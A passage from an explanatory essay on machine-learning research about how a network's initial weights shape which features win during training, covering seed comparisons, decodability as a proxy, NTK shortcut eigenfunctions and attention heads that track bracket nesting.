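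That comparison now looks unreliable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the first saved versions of the models and found that the runs with supposedly different initial weights had the same initial weights and data order as the original model. It describes them as perturbed reproductions of the original run. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original model's as those of the runs with a different data order. The distance between two trained models' weights is therefore a poor guide to how much their starting points mattered. The main comparison of seeds doesn't have this problem, because the three ordinary seeds that were checked did change the initial weights.

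### Why nobody can calculate the score

A direct test of the theory would check whether the feature with the highest score before training wins. Nobody can yet calculate these scores for image and language models, because nobody can list the competing directions at initialization. Colour or shape might be a single direction in a later layer, but that layer's inputs change during training. A grammatical rule is even harder to identify, because it is a computation that may involve several layers, and no part of the initial network has to correspond to it.

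Of these measurements, decodability in the untrained network is the closest substitute for initial alignment. Hermann and Lampinen used it to compare colour, shape and texture, and it ranked them correctly. They didn't test whether shape wins more often in networks where it happens to start out unusually decodable. That would be much closer to a test of initial alignment.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) is a step towards listing the competing features. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network learns in the lazy regime, and identifies shortcuts with the patterns that such a network learns fastest. It also measures the availability of particular labels during training. When there are several shortcuts, this measure can't detect one that the network learns later than another. The list also leaves out feature learning because it is based on the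 lazy regime.

Li and colleagues can predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar strings, but only by examining it after training. They looked for attention heads that track whether brackets are properly nested. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But disabling some of these heads made a model follow the rule more closely, so the heads were not simply carrying it out. Tracing such a head back to its initial weights might therefore not reveal the feature that won the competition.
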